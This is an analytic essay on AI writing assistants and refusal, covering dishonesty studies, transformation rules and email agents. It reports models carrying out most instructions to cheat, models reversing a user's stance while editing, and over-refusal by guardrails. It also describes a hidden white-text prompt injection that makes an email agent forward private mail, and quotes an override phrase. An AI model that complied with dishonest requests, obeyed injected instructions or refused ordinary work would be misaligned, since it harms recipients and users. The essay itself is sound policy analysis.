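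The team then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language and recruited 975 others to carry them out. When told to cheat fully, the human helpers often reported the rolls honestly, although they earned more for complying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98% of these instructions, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. In another task, participants declared their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while the models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

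Adding a warning reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness did less than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, attached to the user's own instructions. This is discouraging for writing assistants, because nobody can write a separate ban for every possible lie. The models tested are now old, and current ones may behave better. The results also don't contradict the evidence that models refuse too much, as in Pattison and colleagues' study of unfair rules, because a model may refuse alarming topics and still help with a mundane lie, such as misreporting a die roll.

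The comparison with a secretary has limits. Köbis and colleagues' human helpers risked a few cents by refusing, whereas a secretary might risk her job. Most people never had a secretary and wrote their dishonest letters alone, so for them the assistant doesn't replace someone who might have objected. When people gave instructions in ordinary language in the die-roll task, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from humans, although they asked for slightly more in the tax task. The argument is strongest on what happens after a dishonest request, because people sometimes refuse where these models usually didn't.

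### How people divide credit and blame

A company might think it had nothing to answer for if readers always blamed the sender alone. For *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, a fictional blogger who skims a post and publishes it. American participants gave Robin about 25 points less credit out of 100 for a useful post if a standard language model had written it than if Robin had. When the post was full of harmful disinformation, using AI did not significantly reduce the blame in any country with a valid comparison, and British participants blamed Robin more for using it. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes the user's position as "losing on both sides".

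Blame shifts from the user to the AI when the AI has more say in what happens. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI system that steals money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen the method, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. Adding the developer to the story made participants see the user as less of a cause of the harm. Hacking is very different from writing letters, but a writing assistant also has more say when a man asks for a letter that will "get her to withdraw her statement" than when he asks it to polish a threat he wrote himself.

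In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), people who let AI take the lead on an argumentative essay were less willing than unaided writers to accept responsibility for deceptive or biased content. Readers in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) attributed the least authorship to people whose articles contained AI-generated content, and slightly less than usual to those who used AI only for editing.

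Labelling a message as AI-assisted can also soften a reader's judgment of an unkind sender. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine a friend blaming them for a badly received neighbourhood event. Participants took the message as weaker evidence that the friend was cold if it carried a note that AI had helped with it. They also took an apology with such a note as weaker evidence of warmth.

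These findings describe opinion, which could be wrong about who deserves blame, but they do point to a practical danger with drafting. The writer may feel that the software wrote the letter, while the company's terms attribute it to the writer, so neither takes responsibility for checking it. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) argues that developers, institutions and users share responsibility without diluting it. The husband can be fully to blame for his threat even if the company is somewhat to blame for polishing it.

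### Defences outside the model

The most important objection to refusal accepts that fraud is bad and that companies have some responsibility for it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) argues that the model is usually the wrong place to prevent misuse. Applied to email, the argument is:

1. Whether an email is harmful often depends on facts outside its text.
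2. The model that writes it doesn't have those facts, and a dishonest user can withhold them.
3. So the model will help with some harmful emails and refuse some harmless ones, however well its makers train it.
4. Scanners that check incoming mail, lists of dangerous web addresses and people who investigate suspicious accounts have more of the facts.
5. So the main defences belong there.

A phishing email can read exactly like a regular email. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. To refuse every phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all, including honest marketing. A more intelligent model wouldn't solve this, because the text of an email doesn't reveal what the linked page contains.

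Narayanan and Kapoor still think models should refuse to produce material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also think companies should look for misuse afterwards, since it is easier to see in hundreds of requests from one account than in a single request. And they hold that developers have a moral obligation to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, because they profit from the good ones.

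Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the system around it, so blanket statements about where they belong are unhelpful. This reply corrects the argument's emphasis more than it refutes it, but it raises the practical issue of which harmful letters a model can recognise.

### Which harmful messages a model can recognise

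| Message | What the text shows | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Withdraw your statement or I'll burn your house down" | A threat | Whether it belongs to a novel |
| A paragraph of slurs about the recipient | Abuse | Whether the writer is quoting someone |
| "I know which school your daughter goes to" | A remark about a school | The sender's history with the recipient |
| "Your cashier is stealing from you" | An accusation | Whether it is true |
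| An invoice for £4,000 | A request for payment | Whether anyone did the work |
| A request to open a project file | Ordinary office business | What the file contains |

Threats are usually easier to recognize from their text than frauds, because a threat usually works only if the recipient understands it, while a fraud works only if the recipient doesn't, so its text tends to look innocent. Some threats are harder to recognize because they rely on what only the sender and recipient know, and a stalker can send two hundred polite messages that are frightening only because there are so many. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger for fraud than for open threats.

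A model can most reliably recognise an open threat, but its help adds little to one, since "I'll burn your house down" is frightening without any polishing. Its help seems to matter more to fraud, where speed and fluency are valuable, but it recognises fraud least reliably. This is awkward for supporters of refusal, although a model can still catch a careless fraudster who explains what the email is for. Drafting gives more opportunities for this than correcting, because the user has to describe the task.

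Downstream defences show the opposite pattern. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an 11-month study of AI-written phishing aimed at about 9,000 staff. Its detection model identified 98.96% of AI-written phishing emails. That is encouraging, but real attackers will adapt. The study also found that staff who had fallen for earlier campaigns were two to three times as likely to fall for AI-written ones, even after training.

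Scanning incoming mail helps the woman who made the police statement much less. The threat frightens her as soon as she reads it, and a scanner that hid it might prevent her from seeking protection. A company therefore has a better reason to refuse to help write an obvious threat than a message it only suspects is fraudulent.

Moving defences elsewhere can also reduce users' privacy. Looking for misuse across an account means keeping records of what someone has written, including drafts she never sent. Someone who opposes refusal because drafts should stay private therefore can't adopt all of Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative, though she could accept scanning messages after they are sent and reject monitoring drafts.

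### Refusing for the sake of reputation

A company may also refuse a request because it doesn't want a journalist to publish a screenshot of the result. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that when developers find a model producing "dangerous" information, fixing it helps them avoid bad press. Developers are less happy to find that it can write emails that work equally well for marketing and fraud, because they can't fix that and would have to admit it. Such incentives encourage companies to focus on refusing embarrassing requests, such as one for a crude birthday joke, rather than on preventing harmful uses that are harder to spot, such as a plausible false invoice.

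*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes developers' reputations from their moral responsibility, but notes that judgments about their responsibility often drive their reputations. A company that refuses to polish an open threat may be both protecting its name and doing the right thing. A refusal can also be worthwhile without preventing the harm. A locksmith has a good reason not to open a stranger's door for a burglar, even if another locksmith will.

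But the locksmith is the one who loses a customer when he acts on his principles. When a company avoids involvement in wrongdoing through a rule that also blocks hundreds of honest complaints, the rule mostly hurts its users. The locksmith's reason is a good one for refusing open threats, since few innocent people need help with those, but it doesn't justify refusing angry letters in general.

Outsiders can rarely tell which motive is behind a rule. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to publish regular reports on misuse, and for writing assistants these could include what people do after a refusal. If most people then write and send the letter themselves, the refusals protect the company's reputation much more than they protect the recipients.

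## Transforming a user's text and composing new text

An assistant transforms text when it corrects, translates or summarises what the user supplies, and composes when it produces substance the user did not supply. A company that wants to respect its users without helping anyone write threats could let its assistant transform text freely and apply content rules only to what the assistant adds. If a woman wrote an email complaining about the builder who left her kitchen unfinished, the assistant would correct her commas however rude she was, but it might decline to think up new accusations against him.

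This compromise fits the arguments about typewriters, libel and complicity, which all gave more reason for concern about drafting than about correcting. But it needs a workable line between the two, and many ordinary requests fall close to that line.

### OpenAI's exception

The Model Spec, a public document from OpenAI (2025), describes how the company's models should behave in ChatGPT and in other companies' products. The October 2025 version restricts several kinds of content but makes an exception for content that the user has directly provided. A model should agree to "limited requests to transform or analyze" such content even when it would have to refuse to write the same thing itself. The tasks listed are translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting and improving grammar.

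In one example, a user asks the model to translate into German a question about whether cannabis is legal and where to get it, and the model does. In another, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model makes the spreadsheet because the user already has the numbers, although it would refuse to look up a mayor's personal phone number.

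How much the exception allows depends on the material:

| Material | Writing it on request | Working on a copy the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Never | Never |
| Dangerous instructions, private personal data | No, even for research | Yes, within limits |
| Erotica, gore, hateful material | Only in suitable contexts, such as education | Yes, within limits |
| Help with an illegal plan | No | No |

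The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec already applied its ban on sexual content involving minors to transformations of a user's text, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

The main limit is that the model should output only material drawn from the user's own input. It may not add new disallowed content, refine dangerous details, guess at missing parts or correct instructions for a harmful act. For example, it may translate a pasted poison recipe for a content moderator, but it may not supply a missing step. The user also has to provide the text itself, not just a title or a link, so the model can translate pasted song lyrics but should not reproduce a song from its name.

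OpenAI also limits the exception to information, so a model should not carry out a prohibited action just because the user calls it a translation. An email assistant asked to polish a message should therefore not treat the request as permission to send it. Sending an ordinary email isn't prohibited, but the Spec names it as an example of a hard-to-reverse action that needs extra care.

The company has since revised the Spec at least twice. The August 2026 revision dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and models' descriptions of their own abilities, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The October revision, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The company's notes on the two revisions, reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*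 (2026), don't mention the transformation rule. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". So the exception has probably survived, although its wording may have changed.

According to a new passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email and help her think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. A model that followed this advice could ask the woman with the unfinished kitchen whether she really wants to call the builder a thief, but it should not soften the letter for her own good without telling her.

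### The reasons for treating supplied text differently

OpenAI explains the exception briefly. Set out in steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Someone who already has a text gains little power to do harm when software changes its form.
2. Simpler tools can make many of the same changes.
3. Many people have legitimate reasons to transform harmful text, such as moderators who have to classify it.
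4. The model often lacks the context to tell these people from the ones who mean harm.
5. So the model should transform the text, and the company should deal with misuse in other ways, such as monitoring for unusual activity.

The company makes the fourth point only to explain why the Spec leaves blocking and monitoring to other systems. But the argument depends on it, because a model that could recognise dishonest users could refuse them and help everyone else.

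The first premise works best for dangerous information. A person who has instructions for making a weapon learns nothing from a copy with better punctuation. A harmful letter is different because the person it would harm hasn't read it yet. The sender could still send the rough version, so the assistant contributes only the difference that polishing makes. Polishing adds almost nothing to the harm of a crude insult, but it may add considerably to the harm of a fraudulent invoice, since clumsy English is one of the signs that make people suspicious. A translation can be responsible for all of the harm, because a threatening letter from a man who speaks no Polish can't frighten a neighbour who reads only Polish until someone translates it.

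The second premise is a partial answer to the Polish example, because free translation software has existed for years. But it supports only part of the exception. OpenAI mentions encoding, formatting, spell-checking and translation as changes that are possible without advanced AI. It does not mention paraphrasing or summarising, and older software could not reliably make a furious paragraph professional. So the case for correcting any letter is stronger than the case for changing its tone, although the exception seems to cover both.

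An assistant protects nobody by refusing to translate or summarise abusive messages for the victim or her solicitor. Someone who receives abuse in a language she can't read needs an accurate translation, and her solicitor may want a summary of two hundred messages from the same stalker.

The exception does not override a separate rule that the model should refuse to help with illegal conduct, including by making "improvements to user-provided plans". The user's stated purpose can determine whether the model should refuse. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model calculates the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who merely asks, but refuses the same calculation to someone who wants to buy enough explosives to build it. The husband who wrote "Withdraw your statement or you'll regret it" revealed his purpose in the letter itself, so the model should probably decline even to fix his commas.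 If a user's purpose is unclear, the model should normally assume the best, and it should never question the user in order to decide whether to refuse.

Scams mostly fall outside these rules. OpenAI bans them in its usage policies but says they are hard to address through the model's behaviour, because they depend on how people use a text after the model produces it. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point about phishing emails.

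### Two advertisements for a roommate

OpenAI gives two examples to show which exclusions a model should include when it composes text. In the first, a user asks for a classified advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn, "someone fun and active", and adds "No white people." The model should write the advertisement without the exclusion and explain why it left it out. In the second, the same request ends with "No parents" instead, and the model should include the exclusion rather than refuse.

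The first exclusion falls under a ban on hateful content about protected groups. The Spec gives race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability as examples, but doesn't mention parents. Housing law may differ, since the organisations that sued Roommates.com also objected to its questions about children.

Both examples are composition, which can add a lot to what the user wrote. The model's version describes a bright, spacious apartment with two bedrooms, although the user mentioned neither the light nor the number of rooms.

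Suppose the user writes the whole advertisement herself, including "no white peple", and pastes it in for a grammar check. The exception suggests that the model should correct it. OpenAI places the ban on hateful content among its rules for sensitive material, which the exception can override, and fixing a misspelling adds no new content. But the exception does not override the rule against helping with illegal conduct, and a racial exclusion in a housing advertisement may be illegal. The Ninth Circuit has ruled that federal housing law does not cover people's choice of flatmates, though that ruling does not bind courts in New York. Careful readers of the Spec could therefore disagree about what the model should do.

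If the model does correct the advertisement, the user can get in two steps what she couldn't get in one. She asks for an advertisement, types the missing words into it and asks for a proofread. Even without this loophole, the original refusal could not have prevented the advertisement, because typing three words takes a couple of seconds. The rule mainly determines which words the software supplies. That still matters if a helper's blame depends partly on how much they contribute, as Lepora and Goodin think, since a company that writes a racial exclusion has contributed more than one that corrects its spelling. Closing the loophole by making the proofreading tool reject discriminatory advertisements might also block a complaint from a tenant who was quoting one.

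The case is harder if she asks the model to make her advertisement more appealing. The model might describe the apartment as bright and spacious and leave the exclusion unchanged. Those additions would be harmless in themselves, but they would help a discriminatory advertisement attract more replies. The description is not "drawn from the user's own input", which under the Spec counts against adding it, but it isn't new disallowed content either. Refusing is the better answer, because the user wants help making the advertisement more effective, and the model would have to invent material to provide it.

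### Apple's setting for app makers

Software that does not distinguish transforming text from composing it can block harmless uses. After Apple opened its small on-device model to other developers in 2025, some reported that its guardrails blocked news summaries and a personal journal. In both cases the text already existed. News stories often describe violence, and people write about their worst days in their journals, so a filter that looks for disturbing words will find many in harmless material.

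Apple has acknowledged such false positives and provides an optional setting, "permissive content transformations", for apps that work on text their users supply. With the setting on, the guardrails no longer block a request to summarise an article just because the article is upsetting.

The setting has two limits. First, it applies only when the model returns ordinary text. If the app asks for structured output, such as a table of players and scores, the usual guardrails stay on. This may be relevant to the developer who couldn't get a harmless sporting name past the guardrails, because that app was requesting structured output. Second, the model can still refuse on its own, as it did with political news.

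Complaints continued in 2026, including the report that refusals jumped after an operating system update. The developer's figure is anecdotal, but it suggests that an app maker can choose the right setting and still suddenly lose a working feature.

OpenAI expects the model to determine from each request whether it is transforming a user's text or composing new text, while Apple lets the developer declare that an app does transformations. Apple's approach relieves the model of this difficult judgment but depends on the developer correctly predicting what users will do. For example, someone could ask a summarising app to write a threat from scratch.

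A filter that scores a passage for violence can recognise a death threat, but the score doesn't show who wrote it. A faithful summary of a murder trial may contain many of the same words as a newly invented threat. To apply the transformation rule, the filter would have to compare the output with the input and judge only what the model had added.

### What is known about compliance, and other companies' rules

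Publishing a rule does not guarantee that models follow it. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the tested models, scored each answer five times from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

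These scores are for the whole Spec, and Guo and Wolfe give no separate score for the transformation rule. Such a score would mean little, because there were fewer than three conversations per point on average. They also used simple, everyday requests without deliberate tricks, so the results don't show what happens when someone disguises a request for new text as a grammar fix.

Tsirtsis and colleagues' experiment with tweets gives a rough idea of how models treat supplied text. The models rarely refused to improve a post, but they more often broke the other half of the rule by reversing a post's position, which adds something the user did not supply. Claude Haiku also went beyond transformation when it reversed a student's argument while correcting grammar, though nothing it added was dangerous.

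Neither Anthropic nor Google seems to publish an equivalent exception. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, the model should weigh several considerations, including how much its help adds to what is freely available and how directly it would contribute to a harm. These considerations would usually favour correcting a rude letter over composing one, but they don't put the two in separate categories. More generally, Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A rule makes it easier for a user to predict what will happen to her letter. Anthropic's approach could cope better with the man who needs his threat translated into Polish, because the model could consider how much the translation matters.

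Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI forbids users to generate or distribute harassment, for example, but allows exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. These exceptions depend on the text's purpose. A person who wants a bitter private letter proofread has no educational or artistic purpose, even though she wrote every objectionable word herself.

### Requests near the line

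Suppose a man writes "you pay or i come to you house" and asks for better English. The assistant returns "Pay me, or I will come to your house." This is transformation, because the assistant improved only the English; the demand and the threat were already his. If the assistant should refuse, the reason must be what he is trying to do. So a company that adopts the middle position still needs a second rule for obvious wrongdoing, like the one in the Model Spec.

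Slurs are hard to translate because two languages rarely have insults of exactly the same force. The translator has to choose a word, and one much worse than the original adds to the insult. Making that choice doesn't turn the whole task into composition. Sign language interpreters aim to convey what the signer means, and the same standard applies here, so the model should look for the word closest in force. If it substitutes a polite word, a woman who asked for the translation won't know what someone has called her.

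Expanding notes into a letter can add substance that the user doesn't notice. Suppose a shop manager types "late 3 times, till £40 short Friday, customer complained" and asks for a formal warning to an employee. "You have arrived late on three occasions" adds only grammar, but "You removed £40 from the till" adds an accusation of theft, because the note records a shortage and not who caused it. The manager may miss the addition because it sounds like something she meant. An assistant could do most of this job by transforming the notes, but it would have to avoid explaining facts that they merely list.

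A change of tone can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a customer writes, "You have ignored me for a month and I am furious," and asks the assistant to make the message more menacing. The assistant could use colder words and shorter sentences, but a menacing message usually has to give the reader something to fear. If the assistant writes "I know where you work, and I would hate your boss to hear about this," it has invented a threat. The customer asked for menace but didn't supply a threat, just as someone who asks for a more convincing letter hasn't supplied evidence. Inventing the threat is composing new text, even if the customer requested it by pressing a button next to "Friendly" and "Concise".

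A request to transform a user's text can be worse than a request to compose new text. The husband's threat is still a threat after the assistant makes it sound professional, so the assistant's help can be harmful even when it adds no substance.

### A difference of kind or of degree

A single statement can nearly always be classed as either transformed or composed, because either the manager wrote that the employee took the money or she did not. Most rewritten letters contain both kinds of statement, so whole letters differ only in how much of each they contain. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues is consistent with this. Distortion decreased when writers supplied more material, but even a full paragraph did not eliminate it.

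The number of changed words is a poor guide to whether an edit changes what a text says. Deleting one "not" can create a libel, as in Kozinski's example, whereas reorganising a rambling letter might change nearly every sentence without altering any of its claims.

A company could apply the distinction more consistently by separately judging each claim, demand, threat or instruction in the assistant's version of a letter. Those already in the user's text at about the same strength would count as transformation, and the rest would have to pass the content rules for newly composed text. Most additions, such as "I look forward to hearing from you", would pass easily, so the company would need to classify precisely only the few that might do harm.

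This test would still leave some disputes about implication. If the woman with the unfinished kitchen writes that the builder took her deposit and vanished, people could reasonably disagree about whether "you have kept my money dishonestly" repeats her accusation or strengthens it. The AI Act's exemption for edits that don't substantially alter the meaning will raise the same question. No definition of "new substance" is likely to settle every such case, but a company can still use the test to treat a corrected spelling differently from an accusation of theft that the user never made.

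The comparison that shows the company a new accusation can also show it to the user, if the assistant highlights whatever it has added. She could then delete "dishonestly" before the builder reads it.

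## Whether being embedded should change the rules

Microsoft's Copilot for Word, Outlook and other programs runs partly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own chatbots anyone can open on the web. Microsoft's description of Copilot gives OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as examples. This means the same model could receive the same paragraph in a word processor and on a public website, so any reason for different rules must come from the setting.

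One way to test a proposed reason for giving embedded assistants different rules is to imagine that the user copies her whole document into a chatbot. If that removes the difference between the two assistants, the difference was a fact about her text, and the chatbot should take account of it too.

### The document, the user and the employer

An open document can show what a request is for. "Make the stabbing more frightening" is alarming on its own but ordinary in a thriller manuscript. The April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows context to override some default rules without an explicit request. For example, a user who wants the model to talk like a realistic pirate does not also have to ask it to swear. Copilot can supply such context by adding text from the user's files to the request before the model receives it.

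An assistant built into a document tool can see the text around a passage, but that context doesn't always help it judge the passage correctly. A man can type "Chapter 12" above a real threat, and a filter that scores words for violence may do worse with a complete murder novel than with one sentence from it. A novelist can also give a chatbot the same evidence by pasting in twenty pages. Any assistant has good reason to consider the context it has, but this doesn't justify separate rules for assistants built into Word.

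At work, the user is usually an adult whose employer knows her name. According to Microsoft, the employer's administrators can search and audit the information that Copilot Chat logs, so an employee who uses it to draft threats risks discovery. The FCC took a similar approach to fraudulent relay calls when it checked who was calling, not what they said. These safeguards are missing from a phone keyboard, which may belong to a thirteen-year-old, and from a Gmail account in a false name. They come from the work account rather than the embedding, since employers can also buy chatbots for their staff. But a woman describing her husband's violence on a work laptop may not want the IT department to be able to read it.

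An employer may also be responsible for what its staff send. Courts often hold employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and Microsoft's *AI code of conduct* also forbids customers to use its AI services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". If a bank has accepted responsibility for its employees' letters, Microsoft has less reason to second-guess a harsh one. It still has some, because more than one party can be to blame for the same letter. The employer's interests may also conflict with the employee's. A nurse writing to a regulator about her hospital's mistakes would not want the hospital to decide what her software may help her say.

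### Defaults, authorship and the recipient

Some embedded assistants appear whether or not anyone asked for them. Jane Rosenzweig, who directs Harvard's writing centre, tried Google's "Help me write" before its general release in 2023. She recounts in *AI-assisted writing is close to becoming as standard as spell check* that a magic wand appeared every time she opened a document, and she had to close the feature to write by herself. Removing an assistant can be harder still. Bereket (2026), in *How to disable Copilot in Microsoft 365 for an organization?*, described several failed attempts to remove Copilot from an organisation's Office programs. For instance, uninstalling the separate Copilot app left Copilot inside the other programs.

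People who can't easily remove a built-in assistant may still be able to use a different one. The tenant whose assistant won't help with her letter can paste it into another program. An employee whose company permits only one assistant can't, so a refusal hinders her more. Building an assistant in also means that people who never chose it see its suggestions. In the experiments with biased assistants, suggestions shifted people's opinions even when they accepted none of the words. Banning refusals wouldn't reduce that influence, but a working off switch and less biased suggestions would help.

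An embedded assistant's output also looks like the user's own words, because it goes straight into a letter that bears her name, whereas a chatbot's answer first appears as the chatbot's. This probably weakens the company's reputational motive for refusing, since few recipients of a rude email will blame Outlook. It gives the recipient more reason to worry, though, because he doesn't know when software has supplied an accusation. But text copied from a chatbot looks just as much like the user's own. The embedded assistant only removes the copying step, during which she might have reread the text. That is another reason to highlight what the software has changed.

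The most important difference is the recipient. Microsoft describes Copilot's content filtering as protecting users from harmful content in their prompts and in Copilot's replies. This makes sense for someone who might be upset by a chatbot's answer, but much less for a woman correcting her own account of an assault, who already knows what the text contains. The person at risk from an email is the reader, who never accepted Microsoft's terms and has no control over the filter.

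A score for violent content is a poor measure of the risk to a message's recipient. A police report of a murder scores high but threatens nobody, while the threat "I know which school your daughter goes to" may score close to zero. Rules for correspondence should be looser than a typical chatbot filter about disturbing subjects and stricter about threats and deceptions aimed at the recipient. They should not restrict a message just because it is unwelcome, since a builder has no right to be spared a complaint about an unfinished kitchen.

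This difference partly survives the copying test. People can send a chatbot's text to anyone, but the chatbot's maker often can't tell that they will. The maker of an email program can expect the text to be sent to someone, because the program has an address line.

### Microsoft's switch for harmful content

Microsoft already lets some people turn off part of Copilot's filtering. Microsoft (2025) announced the setting in August and released it in September for specialised roles such as legal, investigative and moderation teams. Its guidance for administrators also lists law enforcement and social work, and *Manage harmful content protection settings for Microsoft 365 Copilot (Premium)* (kurtsh, 2026) mentions medical staff. Both commercial and government customers can use the setting.

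By default, nobody can turn off harmful content protection in Copilot Chat. To allow it, an administrator first creates a group containing only the people who need the option, then applies a policy to that group. Only members see a switch marked "Harmful content protection". Every conversation starts with the protection on, and a member who turns it off can't turn it back on in that conversation.

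With the protection off, Copilot can discuss sexual material, violence, hate speech and self-harm. Microsoft's page for users lists a fifth filtered category, "fairness concerns", without defining it. The administrator cannot turn off the defences against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text for the model to read), the copyright safeguards, the biosecurity protections or the image protections. The switch affects only text responses.

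Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether the switch works in agents, the versions of Copilot that carry out tasks. The users' page says it works in both Copilot Chat and Microsoft agents, but the administrators' page says the policy doesn't affect agents, which keep their default filters. The policy's own wording supports the administrators' page. Asböck's *Admins can configure harmful content protection in Microsoft 365 Copilot* quotes it as saying that the policy "only applies to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat". An organisation that wants to rely on the switch in an agent would have to test it there.

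The same wording excludes drafting inside Word and Outlook, where Copilot's usual checks apply to both the request and the answer. A detective who can turn the protection off can therefore ask Copilot Chat about a stabbing, but the drafting button in her Word document apparently keeps the standard filter. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* says people can open Copilot Chat from within Outlook, so she can partly get round this by writing the passage in the chat window with the protection off and pasting it into her message.

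Microsoft relaxes its rules in the part of Copilot that most resembles a public chatbot, and apparently keeps them in the parts where people write letters and reports. A supporter of neutral writing tools would want almost the reverse. The reason may be practical, since the exception can end when a conversation does but has no clear end in a document. But a detective needs help writing her report at least as much as she needs to discuss it.

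Employers can also restrict Copilot for reasons unrelated to harm. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) describes a confidentiality label that stops Word, Excel and PowerPoint from sending a file's contents to Microsoft's services. As a result, Copilot can't use the file, and suggested replies in Outlook and text predictions in Outlook and Word stop working. A police force might let its detectives switch off the violence filter but label the case file, which would leave them with no help on the report.

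### The draft code of conduct

*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft published a 37-page draft of rules for its own models on 14 September 2026. The draft, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, puts its own rules first, the policies of "operators" second and users' preferences third. Operators are the organisations and individuals that build products on the models. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that they assume responsibility for appropriate use. An employer could therefore narrow what its staff may ask for, but couldn't permit anything the code forbids.

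Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the draft bars models from generating violent or sexually explicit content. Read literally, this would rule out a murder scene in a novel, and no publisher could lift the ban. It would also be hard to reconcile with the switch in Copilot Chat that lets a customer obtain such text for legitimate work. Microsoft warns that the results may breach its existing code for generative AI services, so it already tolerates an exception to one set of rules. The revised draft would need a similar exception for detectives and lawyers to keep the help they have now.

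The draft does not yet change anything in Word, because Microsoft is not yet training models on it. The company plans to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027. The draft covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Since Copilot uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two buttons in the same program might one day use models governed by different codes, and the user would have no obvious way of knowing which code applied.

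Two of the draft's provisions suit an embedded assistant well. The first requires a model to fail at its task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code, so a tool should not do whatever its user asks. The second gives no authority by default to text in files, web pages and other AI systems' output. A manuscript could still show the model that a stabbing is fictional, but a line in a document saying "the user is a police officer, ignore your rules" would not count as an instruction.

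### Why sending is different

That provision matters most for agents that read and send email. ChatGPT can now do both for people who have connected a Gmail or Outlook account. At launch, most paying users could use the sending feature on the web, according to TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*. iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT’s new send email feature* reports that ChatGPT shows the subject and full text, which the user can edit, and asks for permission the first time. ChatGPT's agent mode, which carries out tasks in a web browser, also asks before sending an email, AARP reports.

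Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* warns that when a user asks Claude to send an email, it writes and sends the message without first showing her the text.

Drafting differs from sending because a person can still fix a draft. Nylas' *Autonomous email agent*, a guide for software developers, notes that a person can deal with a bad draft in one click, while nobody can recall a sent message. It recommends automatic sending for routine mail such as order confirmations, and human review for anything that commits a company financially, contractually or legally.

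Sending without review also removes the best reason for treating the words as the user's. Suppose the tenant tells an agent to "sort out the heating with my landlord", and it emails him that she will leave at the end of the month unless he repairs the heating. She may have given notice on her home without knowing it. The company can't reply that she read the sentence and chose to send it, as it could if the agent had only written a draft.

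In the worst case, the agent sends a message that someone other than the user requested. Engadget describes an attack in which someone emails a user instructions in white text on a white background. The user sees nothing unusual, but the agent reads the hidden text and may forward her private messages to the attacker. An agent that refused nothing would follow instructions from anyone who emailed her. Respect for her autonomy gives the agent no reason to obey the attacker, since she never wanted the messages sent.

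An email program can limit this danger without judging what anyone writes. Spark, for example, lets its users give an agent one of four levels of access to each account: none, reading, drafting for approval, or sending. The program enforces the limit itself, so an agent with permission only to draft can't send, whatever instructions it has received. The limit applies whether the message is a birthday greeting or a threat.

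When a program delivers an email that the user has read and chosen to send, it is acting as a conduit and has almost no reason to judge the email. An agent that composes and sends email by itself is less like a conduit than any drafting tool, so it should stop more often, usually to ask the user.

### Four policies and six requests

Companies could respond to these differences in at least four ways. They could apply chatbot rules everywhere, including the usual filters. They could have no refusals in embedded assistants. They could allow free transformation, applying chatbot rules only to what the software adds. Or they could follow the deployer's rules, so that a hospital or a police force decides for its own staff. Six requests show how the policies differ:

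- A survivor of domestic abuse pastes in three pages she has written for a court and asks the assistant to correct them and cut them to one.
- A detective pastes in notes on a killing and asks for a report.
- A novelist asks for a scene in which one character stabs another.
- A man has written to his neighbour, "Your dog gets out at night. It would be a shame if something happened to him." He asks for a more professional version.
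- A fraudster asks for a fundraising appeal from a children's hospital, to which he plans to add his own bank details.
- A manager asks for a reference stating that a former employee was often late and falsified timesheets, all of which is true.

| Request | Chatbot rules everywhere | No refusals when embedded | Free transformation | Deployer's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court statement | Helps, unless a filter misfires | Helps | Helps | Depends whose account she uses |
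| Police report | Helps, unless a filter misfires | Helps | Helps, but checks what it adds | Helps if the force allows it |
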